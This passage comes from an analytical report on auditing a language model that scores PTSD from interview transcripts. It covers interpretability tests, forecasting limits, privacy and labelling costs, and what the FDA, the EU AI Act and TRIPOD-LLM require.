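Forecasts also need a separate test. After accounting for patients' current PCL totals, Kaliosis and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores correlated at .13 with PCL totals at the next visit, about a year later on average, and at .09 with mental health spending. These gains are real but small. Spending is also a poor measure of need. Someone with severe PTSD who avoids treatment costs little, so a waiting list ordered by predicted spending could put that person last.

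The third row is the easiest to misread because a model can use the right symptoms and still agree poorly with the PCL if the patient mentioned few of them in a seven-minute recording. Replacing the model wouldn't help in that case, but asking each patient about nightmares and avoidance might.

### What the pairing could add in use

**Hidden shortcuts.** A clinic that knew about Ellie's follow-up questions could write pairs in which only the interviewer's words change, and add a seventh direction to the study. Combining performance tests with interpretability is more useful if researchers also use a sparse autoencoder to search the activations for cues nobody has listed. They could then write pairs for each cue they found and put it through steps 2 to 4.

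The PCL has no item on suicidal thoughts, so a model could estimate PCL totals perfectly without reporting that a patient had mentioned suicide. A probe could flag such patients for human review, but only 2 of the 144 hazards in Basu and colleagues' study concerned suicide risk, so their probe's high AUC is almost no evidence that this would work. Many flags would also be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 patients have suicidal thoughts, and a probe flags 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the others, it would flag 45 patients correctly and 95 wrongly, and miss 5. A second prompt that asks the model to quote any mention of suicide might work as well. Neither method can detect thoughts that a patient doesn't disclose, so a clinic should ask every patient directly and treat a probe as a backup.

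Suppose the same sentence about avoiding the site raises the avoidance score by 0.9 in men's transcripts but by only 0.4 in women's. The transcript pairs would reveal this unequal treatment even for a closed model, and activations could help locate the cause. If the sentence moves activations less far along the avoidance direction in women's transcripts than in men's, the model represents the avoidance less strongly, and the developer could work on the prompt's definition of avoidance. If it moves them equally far, the model gives the avoidance less weight later in the computation, and the developer could work on how the model turns evidence into a score.

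**Changes to the model or the interview.** To measure the accuracy of an updated model, a clinic needs patients with known PCL totals or interview results. If it has kept its old transcripts and PCL totals, it can rescore the transcripts with the new model, but this only measures accuracy on old interviews. When the interview changes, the clinic has to collect new answers, which could take months. Meanwhile, it could track how far incoming transcripts lie along each direction. If the average along the distress direction jumped in the week after a new opening question was introduced, someone should check the scores before relying on them. The directions don't carry over to a new model, because it represents the same concepts with different activations, so the clinic would have to repeat steps 3 and 4, though it can reuse the transcript pairs.

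### What it would cost

The study needs a model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with the PCL somewhat better than Llama-3.1-70B did, so a clinic that insisted on an open model might lose some accuracy. A clinic that used a closed model could still carry out steps 1, 2 and most of step 5. Those steps would catch many of the same problems and are a good place to start for a clinic with a small budget.

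Patients' transcripts are private, so the model would usually have to run on hardware that the hospital controls. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes. Saving every activation for one 700-word transcript would take about 1.2 gigabytes more. The hospital should protect the saved activations as carefully as the transcripts, because someone with the same model may be able to recover parts of the text from them.

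Labelled cases are scarce too. The proposed study would need 1,200 pairs, 200 for each of the six symptoms and cues. If two clinicians each spent three minutes on every pair, checking them would take a combined 120 hours, before any patient interviews. Patients who mention symptoms from exactly three groups may also be hard to find.

Eighty layers, three ways of choosing tokens, two ways of finding a direction and four strengths already give the researchers 1,920 versions of the test to choose from. If they published only the most impressive table, it could look specific by luck. They should make these choices with the development half, register them publicly, and then run the test once on the test half. Another team might reasonably have chosen a different layer, so the researchers should also report how much the table changes when they vary each choice.

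A good result could do harm if it led clinicians to trust the tool more than its accuracy justified. The tables show averages over many transcripts. A clinician who read "this model uses avoidance correctly" beside one patient's score might stop looking for mistakes in that score. The internal results are therefore more useful to the people who decide whether to adopt the tool. Clinicians who use it need the transcript and a plain statement of how often the score is wrong for similar patients.

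### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease. A tool that scores PTSD to help decide who needs care would probably count as such software, depending on what its developer says it is for. According to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, none for mental health.

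The committee discussed an imaginary chatbot that treats depression that month, so its advice applies only indirectly to a scoring tool. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted developers to account for false negatives and to address bias and data drift, a decline in accuracy over time. Several members also thought information about the underlying language model could be useful on the label.

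In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. The page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The comment period closed on October 19, and *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports more than 500 responses.

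The FDA's discussion paper proposes testing devices somewhat as doctors are tested, first with standard benchmarks and then in more realistic conditions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists the benchmark's ten proposed parts, all of which concern what the finished device does. Several match steps 1 and 2 of the proposed study, such as performance in subgroups and stability when the input is reworded. Others cover recognising emergencies and expressing uncertainty.

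The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device-regulation specialist describes the monitoring options as repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance. Monitoring would be awkward for a PTSD tool that replaces the PCL questionnaire, because the clinic would no longer collect the answers it needs for comparison. The clinic could avoid this by still giving the PCL to a random sample of patients.

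The closest thing to a request for a model's internals is a voluntary file in which the developer could confidentially give the agency the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and a commitment to announce updates. The file would help with unannounced changes, but it wouldn't show whether an avoidance score depends on avoidance.

An earlier FDA draft guidance has a similar emphasis. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, lists evidence including AUC, missed cases, false alarms, repeatability and subgroup results.

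The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the purpose of interpretability. Basu and colleagues quote its requirement that high-risk systems be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Its article on human oversight also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A developer could try to meet these requirements with documentation, warnings and performance data, without examining the model's activations.

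TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of language models in health care, covers what researchers should disclose, such as the model version, the prompts and how they evaluated the output. It doesn't determine which tools a clinic may use.

None of these appears to require evidence about what a model's activations represent or which of them affect its scores. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators who rely on interpretability should demand proof that it helps people detect and correct errors. A developer could use the proposed study to test whether it helps people detect errors. One group of reviewers would see only the accuracy results from the first site, and another would also see the tables of score changes. Both groups would then predict which of several new sites the tool would fail at.
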